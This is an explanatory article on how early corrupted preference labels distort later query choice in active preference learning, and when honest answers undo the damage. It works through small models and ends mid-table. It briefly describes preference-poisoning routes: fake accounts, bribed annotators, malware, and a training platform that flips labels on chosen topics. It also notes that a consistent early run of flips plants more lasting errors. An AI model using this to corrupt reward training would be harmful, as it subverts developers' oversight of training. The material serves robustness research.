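# How early corrupted preference labels bias later queries in active preference learning, and when the learner recovers

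## How a loop that chooses its own comparisons works

In active preference learning, a system learns what people want by showing them two options at a time and recording which one they prefer. It fits a statistical model to the answers and uses that model to choose the next pair. Developers use this method when nobody can write a scoring rule in advance, for instance to teach a robot acceptable ways of moving or to train a chatbot to give answers that people like. Choosing the pairs saves labour, because many pairs would add little information. But each choice depends on earlier answers, so a wrong answer near the start can change which pairs the system shows later. Whether later honest answers repair the damage depends on the model, the rule that picks the pairs, and how many questions remain.

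### Why comparisons, and the usual model of them

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the standard method for training language models on human judgements. Comparisons are also typically easier and more reliable than absolute scores, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026). But each comparison supplies at most one bit of information (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*), so a system that chooses comparisons at random may need thousands of them.

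Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) explain in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* that, if every answer is correct, recovering the order of n items takes on the order of n² comparisons when the pairs are random, but only about n log n when a sorting algorithm picks them.

The usual model of the answers dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option has a hidden score r, its reward, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

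P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Under this model, a judge picks either option with 50% probability when their scores are equal. The judge picks the higher-scoring option with 73% probability when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Even an honest judge therefore sometimes picks the lower-scoring option, more often when the scores are close. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

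A reward model computes the score from a description of the option, so it can score options that nobody has compared. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the formula. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features. For language models, developers usually take a pretrained network and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. In both cases, the options share parameters, so an answer about one pair changes the predictions for many others. This lets the model learn from few answers, but it also means that one wrong answer can distort predictions about other pairs.

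### One round

An active preference loop repeats the same few steps until its labelling budget runs out.

1. Developers assemble a pool of candidate comparisons. Zhou and Biyik, who learn rewards for simulated robots, pair up recorded stretches of movement.
2. The learner fits the reward model to the preference labels so far (a preference label is one recorded judgement that A is better than B, or the reverse). It also estimates how settled the fit is, either by keeping a probability distribution over parameter values, the posterior, or by training several models and seeing where they disagree.
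3. A query rule gives every candidate comparison a score.
4. The comparison with the best score goes to a judge, whose answer becomes a new label.
5. The learner refits the model and the next round begins.

Zhou and Biyik allow 60 questions in their main experiments. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger loop that starts with no labels. For each prompt, a pool of 30 language models supplies the candidate responses. A set of small networks then predicts a reward and an uncertainty for each response, a query rule picks two responses, and a large language model judges them in place of a human. Melikidze and colleagues report that, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, their results are comparable to or better than those of fixed selection schemes.

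Most learners refit on all their labels. Zhou and Biyik's method updates its posterior from the newest label alone, which makes it fast. However, the method has no step for re-examining an early wrong label that is already part of the posterior.

### Two rules for choosing the next question

A near-tie rule picks the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50. With the model's current scores, that means the pair with the smallest gap:

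choose the pair that minimises |r_A − r_B|

A model-uncertainty rule picks the comparison on which the model's own estimate is least settled. One version uses the posterior variance of the gap. Another, due to Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, uses the expected information gain:

choose the pair that maximises H(answer) − average over plausible parameters of H(answer given those parameters)

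Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome.

Suppose a handful of answers leaves two settings of the parameters equally plausible. For the pair A and B, one setting gives a gap of +2.2 and the other gives −2.2, so the chance that A wins is 90% under one and 10% under the other. The average gap is zero, so the near-tie rule gives the pair its best possible score. The information gain is also high, at 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the answer will help to tell the two settings apart. For another pair, C and D, both settings give a gap of zero. The near-tie rule scores this pair just as highly, but its information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because either answer is equally likely under both settings.

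Asking about close calls can reveal more about a person's preferences than asking about easy ones. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine them, so the decision reveals nothing about the decider. But people would disagree about quarantining a traveller with symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh liberty against public health.

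However, the near-tie rule can focus on too few pairs. On a data set of preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, Maystre and Grossglauser found that it got steadily worse relative to the other methods as the budget grew, because it kept returning to a small set of pairs that were hard to separate.

Zhao and Jun object to choosing comparisons only by the width of the model's confidence interval for the gap between two options. An interval can be wide and still lie entirely above zero, in which case the winner is already known. Their greedy rule scores a pair by the width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap. In a test case with d unrelated comparisons, all clear except one with a small gap ε, the number of labels needed grows as d/ε² under a width-only rule and as d + 1/ε² under theirs.

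### Where wrong labels come from, and why early ones matter

A corrupted label is one that differs, through malice or mistake, from what an honest judge would have given. A flipped label is a corrupted label that someone has reversed. An occasional surprising answer from a Bradley–Terry judge is not a corrupted label, since such answers have some probability under the model.

Preference labels can be wrong by accident or because someone tampered with them. Judges work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) list several routes for deliberate tampering, including fake user accounts, bribed or infiltrated annotators, and malware that submits answers on a user's behalf.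 The training service itself may also be the attacker, and *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that reverses the labels on chosen topics. Wu and colleagues argue that screening is of limited help because preferences have no gold standard and a planted answer can pass for an unusual taste.

Honest disagreement among labelers is a separate problem. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of their methods predicted the answers well, which they attribute to mixing people with different preferences. This is misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce how people answer.

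A model can account for wrong answers with an error allowance ε, the probability it assigns to an answer being wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) expresses this as a mixture. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded answer, the mixture gives that answer probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0 the model assumes every answer is correct, and with ε = 0.5 the answers have no influence. With ε = 0.05 every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so the fit can treat a surprising answer as a mistake instead of shifting the scores towards it.

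The first rounds are vulnerable because one wrong label makes up a fifth of the evidence after five answers, but under 2% after sixty. At the start, only the prior (the model's assumptions before any data) can offset a wrong label, and developers often keep it weak so that the data have more influence. Maystre and Grossglauser found that different prior strengths could give drastically different results, especially for the near-tie rule. Every later choice of question also depends on the early fit.

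Even with uncorrupted labels, selection can be unbalanced while the model is poor. *RAIDAL* (2026), a study of active learning for sign-language recognition, measured how far its selected batches over-represented the most common signs. The excess was 3.5, 4.7 and 3.7 percentage points in the first three rounds and disappeared by the fourth. A variant with the same filter under-represented those signs from the start, so the early excess does not always occur. Some designs avoid relying on early fits. For example, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm starts with a warm-up phase whose questions do not depend on any answers.

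### From a wrong label to a lasting error

An early corrupted label can bias which comparisons the learner requests later. If a judge records that B beats A when an honest judge would have chosen A, refitting shifts the scores of both options and of others that share their features. This shift distorts the model's uncertainty, so the query rule picks different comparisons than it otherwise would. Even if all the new labels are honest, they may not correct the error, because they are for pairs that don't test it.

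Corrupted labels can produce false certainty, where the model assigns high confidence to a wrong preference, or false doubt, where it assigns low confidence to a preference that an honest answer would make clear. Under a near-tie rule, false doubt tends to correct itself, because the pair now looks like a tie and the rule selects it, which brings in an honest answer within a question or two. Under false certainty, the pair doesn't look like a tie, so the rule selects other pairs.

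Zhao and Jun's main algorithm has such a step. Once the estimated gap for a comparison passes a threshold, which halves every round, the algorithm removes that comparison from its list of unsettled ones. Their proof that these removals are almost always correct assumes that judges follow the model and make only random errors, so it doesn't cover a run of planted answers.

The damage from a wrong answer can also be limited. Maystre and Grossglauser study Quicksort, a sorting method that never asks about the same pair twice and infers most of the order from indirect evidence, so one wrong answer misplaces other items too. They prove that the total misplacement across all items is at most twice the sum of the true rank distances between the wrongly judged pairs.

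A wrong label can also cause a lasting error by changing the pool of candidates. Developers commonly train a policy, the system that produces the behaviour or text, to earn a high score from the reward model. In the standard formulation that Liu and colleagues set out, the trained policy produces a response with probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ sets how tightly the policy stays near its starting point. A wrong label that lowers a response's reward by 2.3τ makes that response about ten times rarer relative to others. If the policy also generates the next round's candidates, judges seldom see good responses of that kind, because the query rule can only select comparisons from the pool.

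Early labels can affect which comparisons are available later if the learner's own policy generates the behaviour being compared. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) notes that earlier active methods needed fresh behaviour from that policy, but it avoids this effect by drawing its comparisons from existing recordings. The effect is also absent from the loop of Melikidze and colleagues, because its thirty models do not change between rounds.

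### Telling the two effects apart

The direct effect of a corrupted label is the change it makes to the fitted model when the set of queries stays fixed. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this effect on its own, using a data set that is complete before training begins. They show that flipping one label shifts the training gradient (the direction in which fitting pushes the parameters) by an amount that does not depend on the current parameters. In a linear Bradley–Terry model, a label y, equal to 1 or 0, contributes (y − p)x to the gradient, where p is the model's predicted probability that y = 1 and x is the difference in features between the two options. Flipping the label therefore adds or subtracts x, whatever the value of p.

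The selection effect is the further change that occurs because a corrupted label alters which comparisons come later. It builds on the fact that selection changes how much weight each error gets. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this reweighting for language models that act as judges. Suppose a judge favours the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on one kind of question and 10 points too seldom on another. In an even mix the errors cancel, but if the query rule draws 80% of its questions from the first kind, a net error of 6 points remains. The paper's method chooses comparisons before any of the current answers arrive, so the analysis does not cover how errors affect later selection.

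The last phase of Zhao and Jun's main algorithm puts every comparison from the main rounds to the judges again and fits the final model only to the new answers. Wrong labels from the main rounds can therefore affect the final model only by changing which comparisons the algorithm chooses.

Most experiments need a control, usually a run with the same corrupted labels but randomly chosen queries. Suppose that early label flips raise an active learner's error from 10% to 16% and a random-query learner's from 14% to 16%. The active learner's error rises by 6 points and the random learner's by 2, which suggests that about 4 points come from the flips' effect on which queries the active learner chooses. If the random learner's error had also risen by 6 points, there would be no sign of such an effect.

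Wrong labels hurt any learner, including one that doesn't choose its questions, so a rise in error alone does not show that a mistake reinforces itself. An active learner is also not guaranteed to beat one that asks random questions, even when the labels are clean. Of the three query rules that Zhou and Biyik tried, only information gain matched or beat random questions for all five of their learners.

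Random queries are an imperfect control because they cover different pairs, so the direct effect of the corrupted labels may differ slightly between the two runs. Replaying the clean run's queries with the corrupted labels is a stricter control. If the policy generates the candidates, the corruption also affects the pool that random queries are drawn from, and only a fixed pool removes that influence.

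Recovery means that the model's error returns, within the labelling budget, to what it would have been in a run of the same loop without the corrupted labels. Falling error alone doesn't show recovery, because error also falls in the clean run as labels accumulate.

Few studies test the whole chain, and each kind of evidence has different limits. Hand calculations on small models show every step but not how large the effect is in practice. Theorems cover every case that meets their assumptions, but the learners that meet them are often ones nobody deploys. Simulations and human studies of adaptive tests can place wrong answers exactly at the start, but they use models far simpler than a neural network. Machine-learning experiments use realistic networks, though many corrupt a finished data set and so miss the effect on which queries are selected. Deployed systems provide examples of real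 manipulation, but almost never a clean run for comparison.

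## What one wrong answer does in three small models

In the three models below, honest judges always answer correctly, so any wrong answer is a corrupted label. In the first two, the learner searches for a single number, first without allowing for errors and then allowing for them. In the third, it keeps separate tallies for unrelated comparisons.

### A search with no error allowance

Suppose a person holds a ticket worth 0.8 to them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner offers a sum of money x and records whether the person prefers the ticket or the money. An honest person prefers the ticket whenever x is below 0.8, so the learner can find the value by halving. Each time, it offers the midpoint of the remaining interval and discards the half that the answer rules out.

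The first offer is 0.5. An honest answer would be "ticket", but someone flips the label to "money". The learner discards everything above 0.5, including the true value of 0.8. Its next offers are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.469, and the person honestly prefers the ticket each time. After ten answers the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.5. Its midpoint is 0.4995, so the error is 0.3005, and further questions cannot reduce it below 0.3.

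The nine honest answers do not correct the flipped one because none of them conflicts with it. A ticket worth 0.4999 would produce the same ten labels. Only an offer between 0.5 and 0.8 could expose the mistake, and the learner never makes one. The interval shrinks as fast as in a clean run, so the learner becomes just as certain of a wrong value.

Random offers would very likely have exposed the conflict. If the learner keeps the flipped first label and makes nine further offers at random, the chance that none of them falls between 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.7⁹, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, no single value fits all the labels. In 80% of all cases, at least two honest labels contradict the flipped one and so outnumber it. Both learners hold the same wrong label, so the difference comes from their choice of questions.

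A flip can do less damage the later it happens. If someone flips the answer to question k, the interval converges to the sum offered in that question, which lies within 2⁻ᵏ of the truth. A flip at the second question (an offer of 0.75) leaves an error of 0.05, and one at the fourth (0.8125) leaves 0.0125. By the tenth question, a flip leaves an error of less than 0.001.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses the general form of this method. The learner holds a list of hypotheses, asks the question that splits them most evenly, and discards every hypothesis that disagrees with the answer. Some preference surveys use a related method in many dimensions, where each answer rules out part of a space of possible tastes.

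The learner can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Asking three times outvotes a single flip but takes 30 questions instead of 10, and two flips among the first three answers still send the search the wrong way. For random errors, Nowak proves that R repetitions of each of n questions succeed with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−R(½ − α)²), where α is the error rate. With ten questions and a 5% error rate, guaranteeing a 95% chance of success by this formula takes 27 repetitions of each question, or 270 answers in all.

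Nowak's other repair builds the comparison with random queries into the method. The learner spends a third of its budget on chosen questions, a third on random ones, and the last third on random questions from the region where the two resulting models disagree. It then keeps the model that makes fewer mistakes on that last third. In the ticket example, the halving search ends near 0.5 and the random questions give a value near 0.8. Most of the remaining questions fall between the two, where honest answers always contradict the halving result. Nowak proves that, with n questions, the kept model's expected error is at most √(3/n) higher than the better model's. This bound is weak for small budgets (0.32 at 30 questions) but useful for large ones (0.03 at 3,000).

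### The same search with an error allowance

A learner can keep every value possible and only change how probable each one is. It starts with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and always offers the posterior median, the sum with half of the probability on either side. Let e be the error allowance. At the median, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, whatever e is. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probability density on the side the answer supports by 2(1 − e), and the density on the other side by 2e. With e = 0.1, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2.

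*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this decades-old method to Horstein's work on sending a number over a noisy channel when the sender can see which bits arrived. Asking at the median is also the best choice for reducing the entropy of the posterior. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses the same update with factors 1 + 2ε and 1 − 2ε, where ε is the amount by which the probability of a correct answer exceeds 1/2. An allowance of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.4.

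In the ticket example with e = 0.1, the same flipped first answer puts 90% of the probability below 0.5 and 10% above it. The next four offers and their consequences follow.

| Offer | Honest answer | Probability above 0.5 after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.278 | ticket | 0.18 |
| 0.401 | ticket | 0.324 |
| 0.470 | ticket | 0.583 |
| 0.571 | ticket | 0.917 |

The honest answer at 0.278 and the two after it don't contradict the flipped answer, but they count against it because they leave less and less room below 0.5. After all three, a value between 0.470 and 0.5 explains all four labels with no mistakes, but that range had only a 3% probability at the start. Only a learner that allows for errors can compare this with a value above 0.5, which requires one mistake. The model assigns a mistake a probability of one in ten, but the range above 0.5 started at 50%. A mistake is now the better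 explanation by 1.84 to 1, so the median crosses back over 0.5.

The remaining offers, up to the tenth question, are 0.762, 0.868, 0.809, 0.776 and 0.794. The median is then 0.804, an error of 0.004. In a clean run with the same allowance, the median after ten answers is 0.7997, an error of 0.0003. The corrupted run is about where the clean run was after six answers, because it used one question on the flipped label and three on undoing it. It stays roughly four questions behind, but the error keeps shrinking, so the difference soon becomes too small to matter.

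#### How many honest answers undo a flip

As long as the offers stay below 0.5, each honest answer multiplies the probability above 0.5 by 2(1 − e). After one flip and k honest answers, that probability is

e · (2(1 − e))ᵏ

The median returns to the correct side of 0.5 when this passes one half. If someone flips the first m answers in a row, the starting probability is (2e)ᵐ/2 instead of e, and the condition for recovery becomes

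(2e)ᵐ · (2(1 − e))ᵏ > 1

Solving for k gives the number of honest answers for each allowance. The last column shows the expected information from one question under the model, 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e.

| Error allowance e | Odds carried by one answer | To undo 1 flip | To undo 2 flips | To undo 3 flips | Bits expected per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
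| 0.25 | 3 to 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 999 to 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 0.99 |

Each tenfold cut in the allowance adds about three honest answers per flip, because a lower assumed error rate means more evidence is needed to override a wrong answer. As e approaches zero, the number of honest answers needed grows without limit, and the method turns into the halving search. With a large allowance such as e = 0.25, each answer changes the model so little that even a run with no flips is slow.

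The formula depends only on the flipped answer having come at the median, so a flip at the fifth question takes as many honest answers to undo as a flip at the first. In the halving search, by contrast, early flips do far more harm than late ones. The Bayesian search is at risk when a run of flips is too long to undo within the remaining budget. At e = 0.1, undoing four flips in a row takes 11 honest answers, so a learner with a total budget of 12 questions would end on the wrong side of 0.5.

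#### Choosing the allowance

Nowak proves a more general result for a learner that reweights hypotheses in this way. At each step the learner asks the question on which the weighted hypotheses are most evenly divided, with a small random element when no question divides them well. If the allowance is larger than the true error rate, the probability of ending on the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially with the number of questions. For N candidate thresholds, the bound after n questions is N·exp(−λn), with

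λ = ¼ · (1 − e(1 − α)/(1 − e) − α(1 − e)/e)

With 1,024 candidate thresholds, a true error rate α of 5% and a target of 95% success, an allowance of 0.1 gives λ = 0.11, so 90 questions suffice, a third of the 270 answers that repetition required. The best allowance in this formula is about 0.19, which reduces the number to 71. When the allowance equals the true error rate, λ is zero, and for smaller allowances it is negative, so in both cases the guarantee is lost. A developer who doesn't know the error rate therefore has reason to guess high, since an allowance that is somewhat too large adds some questions but keeps the guarantee.

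The theorem assumes independent random errors, and a planted first answer breaks that assumption. The proof still applies from the next answer onward, because it bounds the odds against the truth one step at a time, whatever the current weights. One flip multiplies those odds by at most (1 − e)/e, or 9 at e = 0.1. In the example, this adds at most 20 questions to the 90. That bound covers the worst case, and the ticket example needed only three.

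A constant error rate is a strong assumption. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, note that the medians converge exponentially fast when the error rate is fixed, but that real answers often get noisier near the learner's target. Someone who values a ticket at 0.8 answers almost at random when the offer is 0.799. Frazier and colleagues therefore repeat the question at each median until a statistical test shows which answer is more common. The test needs more and more repetitions near the target, so the error falls slightly more slowly than 1/√T, where T is the total number of questions. Halving the error then takes a little over four times as many questions, compared with only a few more questions when the error rate is fixed.

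### Three kinds of comparison with separate tallies

In the ticket example, every answer gives evidence about the same number, so a learner that allows for errors will almost always get evidence against a flipped label. A learner that tracks several unrelated quantities can miss that evidence by asking only about the other quantities.

Suppose there are three kinds of comparison, A, B and C, each with its own unknown rate of "yes" answers. The honest answer for A is always "yes". B and C are true ties, and their answers alternate between "yes" and "no". The learner describes each rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a is one plus the number of "yes" answers and b is one plus the number of "no" answers. The starting point, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally likely. The estimated rate and its variance are

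mean = a/(a + b), variance = ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1))

Someone flips the first three labels on A, so its distribution is now Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0267. B and C are still at Beta(1, 1), and all later answers are honest.

#### The near-tie rule

A near-tie rule selects the query whose estimate is closest to 0.5. The estimate for A is 0.3 away. B and C start at exactly 0.5, and one answer moves either of them to at most 0.67, only 0.17 away. The rule therefore never selects A again, and the learner's estimate for A stays at 0.2 however large the budget. After one question about C, the learner also stops asking about C, because B keeps returning to exactly 0.5. Maystre and Grossglauser saw the same behaviour on their sushi data.

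In a clean run with three honest labels, A would be at Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 0.8, which is also 0.3 away from 0.5. The near-tie rule would never select A in that run either, and the learner would ask the same questions in both runs. The flips affect the estimate directly but have no selection effect, because they change none of the later questions. The damage is permanent because the rule stops selecting anything that looks settled, whether the estimate is right or wrong.

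Replaying the clean run's questions shows that the flips did not steer the near-tie learner's questions away from A. Comparing it with a learner that picks at random, which is a less strict control, wrongly suggests that they did. The random learner needs 12 questions on average to ask the judge about A four times, which is enough to bring A's mean above one half.

#### The variance rule

One simple model-uncertainty rule picks the comparison with the largest variance. B and C each start at a variance of 0.0833, which falls with each answer to 0.0556, 0.05, 0.04, 0.0357, 0.0306, 0.0278 and 0.0247. Only the last of these, after seven answers, is below A's 0.0267, so the learner spends its first 14 questions after the flips on B and C. It then asks about A four times in a row.

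| Labels on A | Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| three flipped | Beta(1, 4) | 0.200 | 0.0267 |
| and one honest | Beta(2, 4) | 0.333 | 0.0317 |
| and two honest | Beta(3, 4) | 0.429 | 0.0306 |
| and three honest | Beta(4, 4) | 0.500 | 0.0278 |
| and four honest | Beta(5, 4) | 0.556 | 0.0247 |

The first honest answer about A raises the variance because it contradicts what the model expected. In a clean run, A would have had the same variance after its first three labels, because Beta(4, 1) is the mirror image of Beta(1, 4), so the learner would also have waited 14 questions before asking about A again. But the next honest answer would then have lowered A's variance to 0.0198, and the learner would have gone back to B and C after one question. Here the flips affect query selection in a helpful way. The learner stays falsely certain about A until it first checks, and then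 the higher variance leads it to ask three more questions about A.

This is possible because new data reduce uncertainty only on average. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of methods for choosing experiments, makes this point about entropy, and it also holds for variance. Before the first honest answer on A, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.8. A "no" would cut the variance from 0.0267 to 0.0198, and the average over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.0222. The honest answer is "yes", which the model considered unlikely.

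*Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in the Beta model, a "yes" always lowers the variance if b is at most 2a, meaning that the odds against "yes" are no worse than 2 to 1. One flipped label gives Beta(1, 2), and an honest answer then lowers the variance from 0.0556 to 0.05. Two flipped labels give Beta(1, 3), and an honest answer then raises it from 0.0375 to 0.04. An early run of flips is therefore more likely than a single flip to make the learner return to the same query once an honest answer arrives.

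The two rules treat A so differently because the near-tie rule uses the total variance of the next answer, while the variance rule uses only the part that more answers can reduce. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the total into the variability of the answers themselves and the model's uncertainty about the rate, which is the reducible part. For an estimated rate μ, the total is μ(1 − μ). With a flat prior and n answers, the uncertainty about the rate is μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3). When the learner turns to A, the total is 0.16 for A and 0.247 for B, but the uncertainty about the rate is 0.0267 for A and 0.0247 for B. For a true tie, the total never shrinks, however often the learner asks about it.

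#### How long recovery takes

Under the variance rule, A's mean passes one half at the 18th question. Asking about A, B and C in rotation brings it past one half within 12 questions, or four rounds. So even the variance rule, which corrects itself, is slower here than a rule that ignores the answers, because it has to work through questions about B and C before it checks A.

Once A's mean passes one half, the model favors the correct answer, but its estimate is still far from what it would be with clean labels. After k honest answers following the flips, the mean is (1 + k)/(5 + k), compared with (4 + k)/(5 + k) with all honest labels. The gap, 3/(5 + k), is 0.33 when the mean first passes one half and takes 25 honest answers on A to fall to 0.1. In the ticket example, a flip's influence decayed exponentially because the model allowed for wrong answers. The Beta model doesn't, so it treats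 the three flipped labels as genuine "no" answers, and honest answers can only dilute them.

#### Mixed labels and false doubt

If the learner starts with two labels on A and someone flips only one of them, A is at Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5, so the near-tie rule selects it. With two honest labels, A would have been at Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 0.75, and the rule would never have selected it. After the flip, the learner asks about A two or three times, depending on how it breaks ties, and the honest answers raise the mean to 0.67 or 0.71. From then on, the rule always selects B.

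The effect is in the same direction under the variance rule. A's variance is 0.05 instead of 0.0375, so the learner gets to A between the fifth and seventh question instead of at the ninth. A consistent run of wrong labels is therefore much more effective than the same number of scattered ones at planting a lasting error in a near-tie learner.

### When an answer can change the next question

A corrupted label can affect which queries are selected later only if the query rule uses the answers. Some rules don't, even when the learner picks questions one at a time and refits the model after each answer.

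The clearest case is linear regression with a known amount of noise, where judges give a numerical strength of preference. Suppose two unknown weights each have a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is also 1, and each question tests one weight. One answer about the first weight reduces its variance to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, whether the answer is +1, which moves the estimate to +0.5, or −1, which moves it to −0.5. A rule that picks the largest variance therefore asks about the other weight next, whether the answer was honest or flipped. The blog post on posterior variance notes the same contrast with the Beta model. With known noise, a surprising observation moves the mean further than an expected one but reduces the variance by the same amount.

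Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that an experimenter with such a model could write down the whole sequence of questions before collecting any answers. The sequence depends on the prior, the form of the model and the assumed noise level. An attacker who flips labels therefore doesn't change the questions, although a developer who assumes more noise might.

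This holds only for rules that choose queries by variance. A near-tie rule in the same linear model uses the estimated gap, which every answer changes, so a flipped answer can change which queries it chooses.

#### Logistic models

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance also depends on the answers. A comparison's information about the parameters is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option wins. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so one answer at p = 0.5 gives as much information as more than five at p = 0.95. The learner doesn't know p, so it uses its current estimate. If flipped labels push the estimate for an even pair up to 0.95, the learner treats the next answer as about a fifth as informative as it really is and is likely to ask about something else. *Optimal experimental design* describes the general problem that, in nonlinear models,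 the information depends on the unknown parameters.

In a model with a single weight w, early flipped labels can lead the learner to ask less informative questions. If a comparison has feature difference x, the reward gap is wx and the information about w is x²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge picks the higher-reward option. The information is largest when the gap is about 2.4, or p = 0.92. If the true weight is 1, the best question has x = 2.4 and an information value of 0.44. If early flips halve the estimate to 0.5, the learner picks x = 4.8 because it expects a gap of 2.4. The real gap is 4.8, so an honest judge picks the same option 99% of the time and the information is only 0.19. If the flips double the estimate, the learner picks x = 1.2 and gets 0.26. In a linear model, the information is proportional to x², so the learner would pick the largest available x whatever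 its estimate of w.

Developers can limit this dependence. *Optimal experimental design* lists several ways to choose experiments when the information depends on unknown parameters. The simplest is to plug in a best guess, but the choice can then be very sensitive to that guess. If the learner updates the guess after each batch of answers, corrupted labels can affect which queries it picks next. Planning for the worst case over a range of parameters, or averaging over the prior, avoids this as long as the learner chooses all its queries before the first answer.

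#### Rules that ignore the answers

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses such a plan to collect human rankings. The method divides the budget among questions so that the largest prediction error is as small as possible. It uses only the feature vectors of the candidate answers, so developers can compute the plan in advance. At most d(d + 1)/2 questions receive a share, where d is the number of features, however many candidates there are.

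Such a plan can also be much better than random choice. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, only one of a large number L of questions provides information about a particular feature. Random choice picks that question once in every L draws on average, whereas the plan gives it a large share of the draws from the start. Corrupted labels can bias the fitted model, but they can't change which questions the judges see.

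Plans of this kind can lose precision. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that they treat the Bradley–Terry model as if it were linear, so they are not guaranteed to be optimal. Their method estimates the information from the answers so far, and they prove that its reward estimates become as precise as possible when the budget is large. It also chooses which judge to ask, using a measure of how reliable each judge is on each kind of question. This makes the loop more efficient with honest labels, but it also lets a corrupted label influence both the comparison and the judge chosen for the next round.

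Zhao and Jun combine the two approaches. Their main algorithm recalculates the weights p(1 − p) from the latest estimate in every round, so its questions depend on earlier labels. The warm-up phase, which chooses questions without using the answers, has to be long enough to make the first estimate reliable. Its length is inversely proportional to the smallest weight among the candidate comparisons. If the most lopsided comparison has p = 0.95, the warm-up is more than five times as long as if every comparison were a toss-up.

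### What these models leave out

In the three-way example, A, B and C have nothing in common, so answers about B can't correct an error about A. Reward models share parameters across comparisons, which can reduce the effect of an error or spread it. Take three options X, Y and Z. If uncorrupted labels establish that X beats Y by 1 and Y beats Z by 1, the model predicts that X beats Z with probability 0.88, and this can outweigh a flipped label on X and Z without another query about that pair. But a flipped label on X and Y also shifts the prediction for X and Z, and the learner may then treat that comparison as settled even though nobody has judged it.

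Honest judges in these examples never make mistakes. With real judges, an honest mistake looks the same as a flipped answer, so undoing a flip takes more questions than the formula gives. At e = 0.1, each honest mistake during recovery takes an average of 2.7 more correct answers to undo. If more than about 27% of the later answers are wrong, the median in the ticket example tends to stay on the wrong side of 0.5.

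The set of possible questions also stays fixed. In the ticket example, the learner can offer any sum from 0 to 1. If a policy trained on the corrupted model supplied the offers, and all of them were below 0.5, honest answers would still move the probability to values above 0.5. But no answer could distinguish between those values, so the probability would stay evenly spread from 0.5 to 1, and the median would settle at 0.75. The error would be only 0.05 if the true value were 0.8, but 0.25 if it were 1, and more questions from that pool would not reduce it.

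## Why adaptive sampling can mislead even with honest answers

An active learner can end up with a wrong model even if every answer is honest. Because it queries the comparisons that look most useful, its labelled set stops resembling the comparisons developers will use the model on. Most research on this sampling bias assumes honest labels, but each known form of the bias is also a way for a few wrong early answers to do extra damage.

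### A group of comparisons that the learner never asks about

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives the standard example. Each comparison has a position on a line and an honest answer of "yes" or "no", and the comparisons fall into four groups.

| Group, from left to right | Share of comparisons | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | no |
| 2 | 5% | yes |
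| 3 | 5% | "no" in the left half, "yes" in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | yes |

The learner's model is a threshold that predicts "no" to its left and "yes" to its right. No threshold fits all four groups. The best one lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies only the left half of group 3, which is 2.5% of all comparisons.

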